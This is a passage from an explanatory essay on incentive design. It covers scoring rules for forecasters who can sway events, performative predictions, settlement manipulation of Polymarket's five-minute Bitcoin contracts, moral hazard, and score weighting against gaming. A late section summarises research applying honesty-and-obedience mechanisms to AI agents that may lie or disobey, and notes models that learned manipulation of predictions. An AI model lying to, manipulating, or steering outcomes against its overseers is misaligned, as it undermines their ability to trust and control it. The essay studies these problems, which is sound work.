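The report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the payment otherwise. A manager who believes the probability is 50% but reports 70% can expect to lose 0.04.

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it reduces even an honest forecaster's pay. An honest manager expects 0.75 when p is 0.5, but 0.91 when p is 0.9 or 0.1. The manager can therefore forecast accurately and still expect an extra 0.16 by moving the depot's chances from 50% to either 90% or 10%. Hiring a second crew to raise the chances pays the same as losing a delivery of concrete to lower them, and losing the delivery is probably less work.

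McCarthy (1956), in an early paper on scoring rules, assumed that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this condition in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and add that most work since then has also assumed that forecasts do not affect the event.

Choosing a different strictly proper scoring rule doesn't remove this incentive. Under any such rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the event's probability, meaning that its graph always curves upward. Some probabilities therefore give a higher expected score than others, and a forecaster who can influence the event has a reason to move its probability toward them. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome,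 has the same bias as the quadratic score. An honest forecaster expects −0.69 when the probability is 50% and −0.33 when it is 90% or 10%.

### Paying for the good outcome

The marketplace can add a bonus of k if the depot opens on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so the rule stays proper. An honest manager now expects

1 − p(1 − p) + kp = 1 + (k − 1)p + p²

If the bonus k is at least 1, the manager's expected payoff rises with p, the chance that the depot is on time, so the manager never gains by making it late. With a smaller bonus, the manager can sometimes gain by doing so. For example, with k = 0.5, a manager who thinks the depot has a 30% chance of being on time gains 0.02 by cutting that chance to 10%.

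Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never rewards actions that harm the designer. They worry that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release could reward sabotage. They characterize all principal-aligned proper scoring rules.

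For a yes-or-no event, an honest forecaster's expected pay, shown by the convex curve, must never fall as the good outcome becomes more likely. With three or more outcomes, protection also limits what the designer can learn. Suppose the depot is worth $10 million if it opens on time, $5 million if it opens late and nothing if it never opens. A certain late opening and an even chance of opening on time or never both have an expected value of $5 million. If the rule paid an honest manager more for one than for the other, the manager could profit by switching the depot to the better-paid prospect, even if the switch made the depot slightly less valuable. A fully protective rule must therefore pay the same for both. It can reward the manager for estimating the depot's expected value, but not for telling the two prospects apart.

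Protection is also expensive when there are many forecasters. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case cost on the order of n times as much as an unprotected one. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a market scoring rule, where the comparison is easiest to see. Forecasters take turns revising a shared forecast. Each pays the previous forecaster's score and receives their own, so the designer pays only for the last forecast, at most 1 under the quadratic score.

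Suppose the shared forecast is 50% and the next forecaster agrees with it. Leaving the forecast unchanged earns nothing. Reporting 0% and making sure the depot opens late earns 1 and costs 0.75, for a profit of 0.25. To remove this profit, the designer must promise that forecaster a bonus of at least 0.5 if the depot opens on time. A bonus promised to one forecaster doesn't restrain another, so the designer must promise one to everybody who could sabotage the depot. These bonuses cost at least 5 for ten potential saboteurs and at least 50 for a hundred, while the forecast itself still costs no more than 1.

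### When the forecast itself moves the event

Boutilier notes that the experts in Shi and colleagues' model act after they report. A forecaster can also change an event just by publishing a forecast. For example, a newspaper that predicts a bank run may start one. Researchers call such forecasts performative.

The quadratic score keeps the site manager honest even if the manager sabotages the depot, but it doesn't keep a forecaster honest when the forecast itself changes the event's probability. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let f(q) be the probability the forecaster assigns to the event after announcing q, so an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(q) = q. They prove that for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't maximize the expected score.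 If f is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions, the forecast that maximizes the expected score is almost never honest, except perhaps when it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose the depot has a 70% chance of opening, and every point the manager adds to the forecast raises the true chance by a quarter of a point, because suppliers favor a site that looks likely to open. An honest forecast of 70% earns an expected score of 0.79. A forecast of 80% raises the true chance to 72.5% and earns 0.795, the most the manager can get. The manager gains only 0.005 by lying, but the forecast is now 7.5 points too high. Oesterheld and colleagues' bound for the quadratic score implies that influence of this strength can produce an error of up to 12.5 points.

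The problem is worse in their bank-run example, where readers respond to the forecast in a way that makes 10%, 60% and 90% all honest. If we apply the quadratic score to their formula, the forecast with the highest expected score is that a run is certain. That forecast makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.946 on average, compared with 0.91 for an honest forecast of 10%.

For events with two outcomes, they found that if the designer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts move the event, some proper rule will bring the error as close to zero as the designer likes. But every such rule rewards accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so the designer might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, and when forecasts have only a weak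 influence on the event, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

Another option is to stop the forecaster from optimizing its influence. Software can repeatedly replace its forecast with the event probability that the last forecast produced, and under suitable conditions this process settles on an honest forecast. If several forecasts are honest, the starting point rather than the score determines which one it reaches. This works for a system whose training the designer controls, but a human forecaster can still pursue the highest-scoring answer.

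*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers audits whose average penalty grows with the forecast's distance from the true probability. Adding these audits to a strictly proper scoring rule reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, however large the penalty. Paying the forecaster a flat fee instead of using the scoring rule, while keeping the audits, does make honesty optimal, because the forecaster can then affect only the penalty. However, the auditor must be able to recognize a wrong probability, and someone who could do that reliably might not need the forecaster. Chan also doubts that designers can easily impose such a penalty on software.

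### Conditional forecasts and rival forecasters

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. In Boeken and colleagues' example, a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Every forecast is wrong because a high one leads to distancing, which prevents the cases, and a low one allows them.

They avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one for each decision the government might make. If the forecast affects cases only through that decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the cases, then the chance of many cases given social distancing no longer depends on the forecast, so a correct answer exists again. But the forecaster may still not want to give it, because some decisions lead to more predictable results than others.

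In a hospital example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care. The hospital gives extra care to anyone with a predicted risk above 70%. If it asks for a single forecast, the best-scoring answer is 70%, so the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. If it asks for one forecast with extra care and one without, honest answers lead it to provide the care, and the forecaster expects a quadratic score of 0.84. Without extra care the expected score is 0.91, because the outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster therefore claims that more than 90% would die with extra care, and the hospital withholds it, so nobody tests the claim.

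Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general prevent this kind of manipulation, and offer two ways around the problem. In one, the designer pays the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, and adds a proper score for the option chosen. The score must be too small to outweigh the difference in value between the best option and the next best. This requires the designer to put a value on every outcome and know that difference.

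Alternatively, the designer can remove the reward for predictability by estimating the p(1 − p) term from repeated outcomes. In the simplest case there are two independent events with the same probability p and outcomes o₁ and o₂, and the forecaster pays a charge of

(o₁ − q)(o₂ − q)

The average penalty is (p − q)², which is zero for an honest forecaster whatever p is. The hospital's forecaster would no longer gain by steering the hospital away from extra care, but it would still face no penalty for a false claim about an option that nobody takes.

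The site manager's extra 0.16 would disappear by the same arithmetic if the marketplace were building several similar depots, but only if their outcomes were independent. A manager who could arrange for exactly one of two depots to open on time could forecast 50% for each and be charged −0.25, a guaranteed profit.

Hudson makes forecasters compete instead. Each of two forecasters receives their own score minus the other's, and the hospital acts on the more favorable forecast for each option. If one falsely claims that 95% of patients would die with extra care and the other honestly says 20%, the hospital provides it. Before subtraction, the honest forecaster expects to score 0.84 and the liar 0.28. When both are honest, both net zero whether or not the hospital provides extra care, so neither gains by steering its decision. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the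 option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and that no symmetric rule can achieve this unless it is zero-sum.

Simulations with eight possible actions and eight outcomes supported the theory. Models trained to compete made more accurate predictions across all the actions than models trained in the usual way, and their users got better results. Competitive training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

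The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which fails when one of them acts in secret. Suppose two managers both believe the depot has a 50% chance, and one of them secretly sabotages it and reports 10%. The saboteur's expected score is 0.91, while the other manager scores 0.75 whatever happens. The saboteur therefore expects to lead by 0.16, the same amount a manager working alone could gain. Competition stops forecasters from gaining by steering somebody else's decision, but they can still gain by acting in secret.

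### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

A bonus for the good outcome is useful only to a designer who prefers one outcome. A platform that takes bets on the price of Bitcoin has no reason to want the price to rise or fall, but it does need a price that bettors cannot profitably move.

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price after five minutes is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. Somebody who has bet on a rise can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price up to that level. This is action gaming, because the price really moves and the feed that settles the contract records it correctly. The bettor doesn't have to interfere with an instrument, as somebody allegedly did at the Paris airport.

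Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such trades. Polymarket's contracts trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could collect more than 60 million records from the five-minute contract. They combined these with trades and quotes from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, between July 2025 and 8 April 2026. The data include 16,073 five-minute rounds after the launch with betting on Polymarket.

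Before the launch, trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of a five-minute interval looked like trading in any other ten seconds. Afterwards, the imbalance between buying and selling in those last seconds, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% larger. A push was most likely to decide the bet in the 6% of rounds where the odds were still close to even with ten seconds left, and in those rounds the imbalance, by the same measure, was 3.9 times as large as in the others. Within ten seconds of the close, about a quarter of the final price move had reversed in the near-even rounds and a tenth in the others. A move caused by real news should last.

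To find the rounds most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues selected the 10% with the largest final imbalance relative to the round's usual level, without looking at the odds or the result. In some of these 1,613 rounds, bettors had given one side at least a 90% chance with ten seconds left, and the final trades went against it. That side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal rounds. Some of this difference would appear whatever the traders' motives, since heavy selling for any reason tends to make a bet on a rise lose. The reversals and the concentration in near-even rounds are better evidence of intent.

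A dealer who has sold bets on a rise might buy Bitcoin innocently, to hedge the risk. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation for two reasons. When one side is almost certain to win, the contract's value barely responds to Bitcoin's price, so a dealer has little to hedge. Dealers' exposure also builds steadily during a round, while the matching purchases on Binance arrive in a burst at the end.

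Dai and colleagues estimate that manipulators made $8.2 million in under two months. This is the combined profit, in the 1,613 rounds, of 821 accounts that each traded in at least five of them and made at least $2,000 there. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the same rounds and dealers lost $0.6 million. The 821 accounts roughly broke even in all other rounds, which they take as a sign that the accounts' advantage came from manipulation. But accounts chosen for their winnings in certain rounds would show the same pattern if they had been lucky there. The study doesn't link any account to a trade on Binance, and it leaves out fees. The $8.2 million is therefore much less certain than the push itself.

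Dai and colleagues propose longer contracts, settlement on an average price, random closing times, limits on bet size, and a tax on Bitcoin trades near settlement. They have evidence on the first two. A longer contract gives the price more time to move away from the line, so a push of a given size decides fewer bets. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which used the same settlement rule, increased the final imbalance by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal.

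Polymarket itself tested the average. A month after the first version of the study appeared, it announced that it would stop settling on the price at a single moment, and from 14 August 2026 it settled the five-minute contract on the average over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds moves this average only a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change began with 79 days under the new rule:

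| | Single price | 60-second average |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in final imbalance since before the contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Extra imbalance in near-even rounds | About 3.3 times that in other rounds | No detectable difference |
| Losses by sides with a chance of at least 90%, when a large push went against them | 27.1% | 2.5% |
| Losses by such sides in normal rounds | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The odds in the right-hand column are from 60 seconds before the close, when the averaging begins. The 921 accounts that met the profit test before the change made $7.4 million in rounds with a large push before the change and $8,000 in such rounds afterwards. Their profits would probably have fallen anyway, because the test had selected them for their winnings, but luck cannot explain why large pushes stopped deciding bets. Manipulators could have responded by spreading their trades over the whole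 minute. Some trading moved earlier, but it was no heavier in near-even rounds, where manipulation would have been most profitable, than in other rounds.

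## Rewarding actions that cannot be observed

Polymarket made it less profitable to push the price of Bitcoin by changing the number it used to settle bets, so it didn't have to catch the people doing it. Designers can often handle hidden actions the same way, by changing what they pay for. The central theorem of mechanism design has covered hidden actions since 1982, although the field is known as a theory of honest reports.

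### Honesty and obedience

Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, extended the revelation principle to agents who know something the designer doesn't and then choose an action the designer can't see. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), explains the result with an imaginary mediator. Each agent tells the mediator in confidence what it knows, and the mediator recommends an action to each. The plan is incentive-compatible if every agent does best by being honest (reporting truthfully) and obedient (taking the recommended action), as long as the others do the same. Economists call the honesty problem adverse selection and the obedience problem moral hazard.

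According to the theorem, some honest and obedient plan reproduces whatever agents would do in equilibrium under any other rule. As in the original theorem's proof, the mediator simulates the old rule, but here it also works out what each agent would actually have done after lying and recommends that action. Forges (2024) notes that the designer's best honest and obedient plan is also the best among all communication processes.

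The plan has to deter sellers from lying and disobeying together, as well as from doing either alone. Suppose some of the marketplace's sellers have easy routes and deliver 95% of orders on time without couriers. Others have hard routes and reach 90% only by hiring couriers, at a cost of 3. The marketplace can't see how hard a seller's routes are or whether it hires couriers. It pays 4 to any seller that reaches 90%, gives a grant of 2 to any seller that reports hard routes, and recommends that those sellers hire couriers.

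| What the seller does | Payoff with easy routes | Payoff with hard routes |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth and follows the recommendation | 4 | 3 |
| Tells the truth and ignores the recommendation | 1 | 2 |
| Lies and follows the recommendation | 3 | 0 |
| Lies and ignores the recommendation | 6 | 1 |

A seller with easy routes loses if it lies and then hires the couriers, or if it tells the truth and hires couriers it was not told to hire. But it gains 2 if it claims to have hard routes, keeps the grant and hires nobody. Economists call this combination of lying and disobeying a double deviation. A designer who checked for lying and disobedience separately, assuming that no seller would do both, would approve this rule.

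The marketplace could solve the problem if it saw either the routes or the couriers. If it saw the routes, it would refuse the grant to sellers with easy ones. If it saw the couriers, it would give the grant only to sellers that hired some, and a liar would end up with 3 instead of 4. When it sees neither, it has to pay the same total for a 90% rate whatever the seller says. It can drop the grant, but then a seller with hard routes gains only 1 by hiring couriers. Or it can pay everyone 6, which is the plan that Myerson's proof would produce. Under that plan, sellers with easy routes tell the truth, hire nobody, and receive what they would have got by lying.

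### What pay can depend on

A recommendation is useless unless the designer can reward following it, and the reward can depend only on what the designer observes. Suppose a seller can handle each order in one of three ways: pack carefully and ship promptly, throw the goods into any box and ship promptly, or do nothing and leave the order to its supplier, which is slow but breaks very little.

| | Cost to the seller | On-time rate | Return rate |
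|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rushed work | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Idling | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the marketplace sees only delivery times and pays a bonus of b for each on-time order, careful work earns the seller 0.8b − 3 and rushed work earns it 0.8b − 1. Rushing earns 2 more whatever the bonus. Any bonus above 2 will stop the seller from idling, but no bonus will get it to pack carefully. Two actions with the same observable consequences bring the same expected pay under every rule, so the agent takes whichever costs less. Asking the seller how it packed won't help, because it can answer "carefully" even if it rushed.

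The marketplace can separate the two by also counting returns. With a charge of r for each return, the seller's expected payoffs per order are:

Careful work: 0.8b − 0.1r − 3

Rushed work: 0.8b − 0.4r − 1

Idling: 0.3b − 0.1r

The seller earns more from careful work than from rushing if 0.3r is more than 2, so the charge must be above 2/0.3, or about 6.67. Careful work also earns more than idling if 0.5b is more than 3, so the bonus must be above 6. With both set at 7, the seller earns 1.9 from careful work, 1.8 from rushing and 1.4 from idling. The charge doesn't discourage idling, because idle sellers get no more returns than careful ones, and the bonus doesn't discourage rushing.

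Sometimes no payment can make the seller choose the desired action, even though every action has different consequences. Suppose that careful packing slows the seller down, so that the on-time rates are 0.9 for rushing, 0.6 for careful work and 0.3 for idling, and the marketplace sees only delivery times. Whatever the marketplace pays, the expected bonus for careful work is halfway between the bonuses for rushing and idling. But careful work costs the seller 3, far above the 0.5 that is halfway between the costs of the other two, so either rushing or idling is always better for the seller.

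Even when the right payments exist, they may be expensive. With the bonus and the charge at 7, the marketplace expects to pay 4.9 per order for care that costs the seller 3. It could recover the difference with a fixed fee of 1.9 per order, which wouldn't affect how the seller packs. This works only if the seller can afford the fee and doesn't mind the risk.

In an example from Myerson's lecture, investors consider a project whose manager has no savings. The project costs them 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. The chance of success is 1/2 if the manager is diligent, but only 1/4 if the manager abuses the position for a private benefit worth 30. Investors who could watch the manager would expect a profit of 20. If they can't, they have to promise the manager 120 for success. Diligence then raises the manager's expected pay by a quarter of 120, or 30, which matches the private benefit. The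 manager expects to receive 60 and the investors expect to lose 40, so they don't invest. They would break even only if the manager could put up 40 and forfeit it if the project failed.

### Which signals are worth using

Return rates are useful because they carry information about packing that delivery times don't. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out exactly when an extra signal is worth adding to a contract. Let a be the agent's action, x the outcome that already determines pay, and y the extra signal. The signal is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits up as

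f(x, y | a) = g(x | a) · h(y | x)

so that, for anyone who knows x, the action makes no difference to the chances of y. Otherwise, some contract that uses y leaves both the designer and the agent better off. This result is the informativeness principle.

Accident insurance is an example. Careful drivers have fewer accidents, but suppose the amount of damage in an accident does not depend on how careful the driver was. Then only whether an accident occurred carries information about care, and the best policy charges a fixed deductible and covers all the remaining damage.

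The principle also justifies using facts that the agent doesn't control. If a snowstorm makes every seller late, the other sellers' on-time rates help show how much of one seller's lateness was due to snow. A contract in Holmström's paper pays a repairman according to how long a machine runs before it breaks down. For the same running time, the contract pays more if the failed part is one the repairman doesn't maintain.

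Pay should respond most to outcomes that are much more likely under the desired action than under the alternative. An on-time delivery is 2.7 times as likely after careful work as after idling, but equally likely after careful and rushed work. A return is only a quarter as likely after careful work as after rushed work. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, calls it surprising that the best contract looks like a statistician's inference from this kind of evidence. In the model, the designer has nothing to infer, having set the incentives and already knowing what the agent will do.

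Holmström's theorem promises some benefit from even a very noisy signal, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use, but it doesn't say how much. The designer may do better to collect a costly signal only after bad outcomes, or at random. Noise also limits how strong an incentive should be. Agents who dislike risk want compensation for pay that swings with the weather, and the designer ends up providing it. In the simplest model, measured output is effort plus noise with variance σ², and the agent receives a share α of it. The best share is

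α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk and c″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the agent should get half of what it produces. If the variance then quadruples, the share should drop to a fifth.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as one of the few general results about moral hazard. It also notes that researchers have judged whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals missing from their contracts. Such an omission isn't always a mistake. Removing oil price changes from an oil executive's pay would eliminate a lot of luck, but Holmström warns that it would also distort the executive's investment decisions. The original theorem covers a single kind of effort, and most jobs involve several.

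### When weak incentives are best

In the early 1990s, Americans were debating whether schools should pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they thought teachers would drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that the opponents could be right even if tests measured basic skills perfectly.

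Their clearest case is a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor is content to work ten hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't care how the hours are divided. The homeowner can ask for five hours on the schedule and five on the details, and the contractor has no reason to refuse. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour on the schedule worth more to the contractor than an hour on the details, so the contractor spends every hour on the schedule. If a house finished without any attention to detail is worth nothing to the homeowner, the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

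This depends on three strong assumptions: an hour on either task is equally tiring, the contractor will do some work without a bonus, and the job is worthless if one task gets no attention. Holmström and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases, in which the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of effort on the unmeasured task rises with that effort, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If drilling basic skills leaves teachers too tired to teach reasoning, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus for test scores should be smaller, perhaps zero. If drilling makes reasoning easier to teach, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger. A designer therefore needs to know how effort on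 one task affects the cost of the other, as well as how accurately each can be measured.

The same reasoning applies when the second task is gaming. Holmström's lecture includes a model in which the measure is the sum of useful effort and manipulation, and the designer values only useful effort. Suppose the cost of each is half the square of the effort. An agent who gets a share α of the measure then puts α into useful work and another α into manipulation, and the total gain after costs is α − α². The gain is 0.25 when the share is one half and zero when the agent gets the full share, because the cost of manipulation then cancels the net benefit of the work. Without manipulation, a full share would be best.

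Holmström gives the real example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that set steep sales targets for its branches. Some managers met them by opening accounts without telling the customers. The accounts existed, so a count of new accounts would have been accurate, but they earned the bank only about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation was far greater. In Atlanta's public schools, where test results also had consequences for teachers, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. Some staff had corrected students' answers, a form of tampering that accurate scoring couldn't have prevented.

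How a reward is structured matters as well as its size. A salesperson with a monthly target may hold sales back for the next month if this month's target is out of reach or already met. Holmström and Milgrom showed in earlier work that, under certain assumptions about risk and timing, the best contract pays the same amount for every sale, so the agent has no reason to shift sales between months. The marketplace's badge for reaching 90% has the same weakness as the sales target. A seller at 80% with three days left in the month gains nothing by hurrying, whereas a bonus for each on-time parcel would still give the seller a reason to hurry.

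Designers can also change the job instead of the pay. If one person teaches basic skills and another teaches reasoning, a bonus for teaching basic skills can't draw effort away from reasoning. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the employer does best by putting the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another. Employers can restrict workers' outside activities too. A salesperson on a fixed wage who can't sell other companies' products has fewer other things to work on while neglecting the employer's customers.

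There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Holmström and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. They also point to fast-food chains, where the owner of a franchised restaurant kept at least 90% of its sales revenue after royalties, while the manager of an identical company-owned restaurant typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Unlike the manager, the owner also benefits if the restaurant becomes more valuable, which balances the strong incentive to sell today. These patterns fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations. For example, contracts for remodeling a home rarely reward punctuality, and Holmström and Milgrom mention that this could also be because homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the clause.

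### AI agents that report and act

Two papers from the fall of 2026 apply honesty and obedience to AI systems that carry out tasks. In Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the designer doesn't know what the agent wants, what it can do or what information it can get. The agent makes a report, receives a recommendation, learns more about the world, and then acts. The recommendation is therefore a plan that depends on what the agent learns, such as "pack carefully if the item turns out to be fragile".

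A revelation principle holds in this setting. If a designer can achieve an outcome in equilibrium with one round of communication followed by rewards, it can also achieve that outcome with a plan that recommends only actions the reported type can take and makes honesty and obedience better for the agent than any combination of lying and disobeying. The proof relies on agents being able to hide an ability but not fake one, so if one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, the first can also pass as the third. Like the older revelation principle, this one shows only that honest obedience is an equilibrium, not that it is the only one.

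Bergemann and colleagues also work out which plans rewards can get an agent to follow. Suppose a software agent packs parcels, and the marketplace sees how it packs them but not what is inside. The marketplace wants careful packing for fragile items and quick packing for sturdy ones. If careful packing costs the agent 3 extra for a fragile item and 1 extra for a sturdy one, no reward for careful packing will work. The agent needs at least 3 to pack fragile items carefully, but anything above 1 makes it pack sturdy items carefully too. If the costs were reversed, any reward between 1 and 3 would work.

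Their general test pairs each situation the agent might face with the action recommended for it, then shuffles the actions among the situations. Rewards that depend only on the action can support the plan if and only if no shuffle would leave the agent better off in total, before rewards. In the first case, packing fragile items carefully and sturdy ones quickly leaves the agent 3 worse off before rewards, while the reverse leaves it only 1 worse off, so such rewards cannot support the plan. A second, similar test covers lies and allows a liar to choose whichever action then suits it best.

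What rewards can achieve still depends on what the designer can measure. If the designer can measure neither the agent's action nor the state of the world, rewards are futile. If it can measure both exactly, it can set a reward for every combination of action and state and get the result it wants. If it can measure only the state, it can get an honest forecast with a proper scoring rule, but cannot use the score to learn the agent's preferences or abilities. These results assume that the designer can use unlimited rewards and outright prohibitions, which is more realistic for software than for a manager with no savings. They also assume that the AI system behaves consistently enough to be described as pursuing some objective, even an unknown one.

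*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, by Guoqiang Tian, extends the analysis to agents whose private information changes over time. Its revelation principle also covers double deviations. Tian separates the effects of hidden information on the designer from those of hidden action. An information rent is the extra that an agent earns because it could have passed as another type, such as the extra 2 that each seller with easy routes earns when the marketplace pays everyone 6. Limits on which claims an agent can make add a second kind of rent. Hidden action shrinks the set of plans that the designer can put into effect, but generally doesn't add a third kind of rent.

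In a variation on Myerson's project, the chance of success depends on the manager's talent, which only the manager knows, instead of on diligence. Investors can ask managers whether they are talented, fund those who say yes, and pay them no more than an ordinary wage. An untalented manager gains nothing by lying, so the investors get their full expected profit of 20 from each talented one. Hidden talent costs them nothing, whereas hidden diligence stopped them from investing in a manager with no savings.

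Tian finds no general rule about whether hidden information or hidden action is the worse problem. In a worked example where an agent's private characteristics gradually drift, the distortion caused by hidden information shrinks by a constant factor each period, because the agent's initial knowledge becomes less useful for predicting its current characteristics. The distortion caused by hidden action does not follow this pattern and arises whenever the plan requires a stronger incentive than the designer can offer. It can affect even the type of agent that hidden information would leave undistorted.

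## Weighting a score so that useful effort pays best

The marketplace got its sellers to pack carefully by combining a bonus for on-time orders with a charge for returns. Many designers, such as teachers and review sites, can't use payments or charges. They can offer only a score, and they control little besides how much weight each measurement gets. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when some choice of weights makes useful effort the best way to raise the score, and how to find those weights.

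They considered two easier remedies and rejected both. A designer could keep the weights secret, but people can infer a rule by watching its decisions, and until they do, insiders have an advantage. Or the designer could score people only on things they can't change, which would stop gaming but also stop improvement.

### Studying, cheating and copying

In the classroom example, suppose the student has a fixed number of hours and each hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test score and the homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework score alone. Studying raises the test score more slowly than cheating does and the homework score more slowly than copying does, so the student would cheat if only the test counted and copy if only homework did.

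Now let the test count for a share w of the grade and homework for the rest. An hour of each activity adds this much to the grade:

Studying: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2

Cheating: 3w

Copying: 3(1 − w)

Studying is best if neither 3w nor 3(1 − w) is more than 2, so the test must count for between a third and two thirds of the grade. If it counted for 80%, an hour of cheating would be worth 2.4 and the student would stop studying. Balanced weights work because studying raises both scores. A review site that counts both ratings and visits benefits similarly, because better food raises both.

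Sometimes no weights make studying the best choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, studying would be best only if the test and homework each counted for at most 40% of the grade, but the two shares must add up to 100%.

### Substitutability

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. Take the action the designer wants, and find the least effort on any mix of actions that would raise every feature at least as much as one unit of the desired action does. They call this amount the action's substitutability, κ. Write yₖ for the effort that goes to action k, and αₖᵢ for what a unit of action k contributes to feature i. For a desired action j,

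κⱼ = the smallest possible Σₖ yₖ

provided that Σₖ αₖᵢ yₖ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature i, and that no yₖ is negative. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

Substitutability is never above 1, because an hour of studying can always replace itself. When cheating and copying each add 3 points an hour, matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. Studying itself is faster, so κ is 1. When they each add 5 points an hour, matching the hour of studying takes 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in all, so κ is 48/60, or 0.8.

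If κ is below 1, no monotone score will get the student to study. A score is monotone if raising the features never lowers it and there is always at least one feature that would raise it. If a plan includes an hour of studying, the student can replace that hour with 48 minutes of cheating and copying, keep both features where they were, and spend the other 12 minutes raising the grade further, so the original plan wasn't the best one. This argument holds for any monotone formula, so a more elaborate one won't help.

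If κ is 1, a simple weighted sum is enough. The proof uses the dual of a linear program, which is a second linear program with the same optimal value. In the classroom example, the dual problem is to choose nonnegative weights that make an hour of studying worth as much as possible while no hour of any activity is worth more than 1. When κ is 1, some weights make an hour of studying worth exactly 1, so no other activity beats it. When κ is 0.8, the teacher can make an hour of studying worth at most 80% as much as an hour of cheating.

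The same check works when effort has diminishing returns, but the weights must change. Suppose that by the end of the student's study time, test scores are rising only half as fast as homework scores for the same effort. This slowdown affects both studying and cheating on the test, so the teacher can correct for it by giving the test more weight. Studying is then best when the test's weight is between 50% and 80%, rather than between 33% and 67%. Whether suitable weights exist depends only on the rates α, but the weights themselves also depend on the student's budget and how quickly returns diminish.

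Only the ratio between the weights matters here, because the student's hours are fixed. In multitask contracts, the size of a bonus also affects how hard the agent works.

### Encouraging several actions at once

Balanced weights can also backfire. Suppose a school wants students to read widely and to practice solving problems. An hour of reading adds 3 points to an essay score, an hour of practice adds 3 to a math score, and an hour of memorizing past papers adds 2 to both. The school can get students to read by counting mostly the essay, or to practice by counting mostly the math, but it can't get them to do both, because an hour split evenly between reading and practice adds 1.5 points to each score, and 45 minutes of memorizing adds the same. With equal weights, an hour of reading or practice is worth 1.5 points and an hour of memorizing is worth 2.

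Kleinberg and Raghavan extend substitutability to sets of actions and show that the proportions of the actions don't affect whether some weights can make the combination a best choice. If some weights make one mix of reading and practice a best choice, then some weights do the same for any other mix that includes both.

Finding the largest set of useful actions that a score can encourage together is NP-hard. The problem is manageable if there are only a few useful actions, or if a single score can encourage all of them. Averaging weights is also risky. In one example, two different sets of weights each get the agent to divide its effort between two useful actions, but the average of those weights makes some gaming worthwhile.

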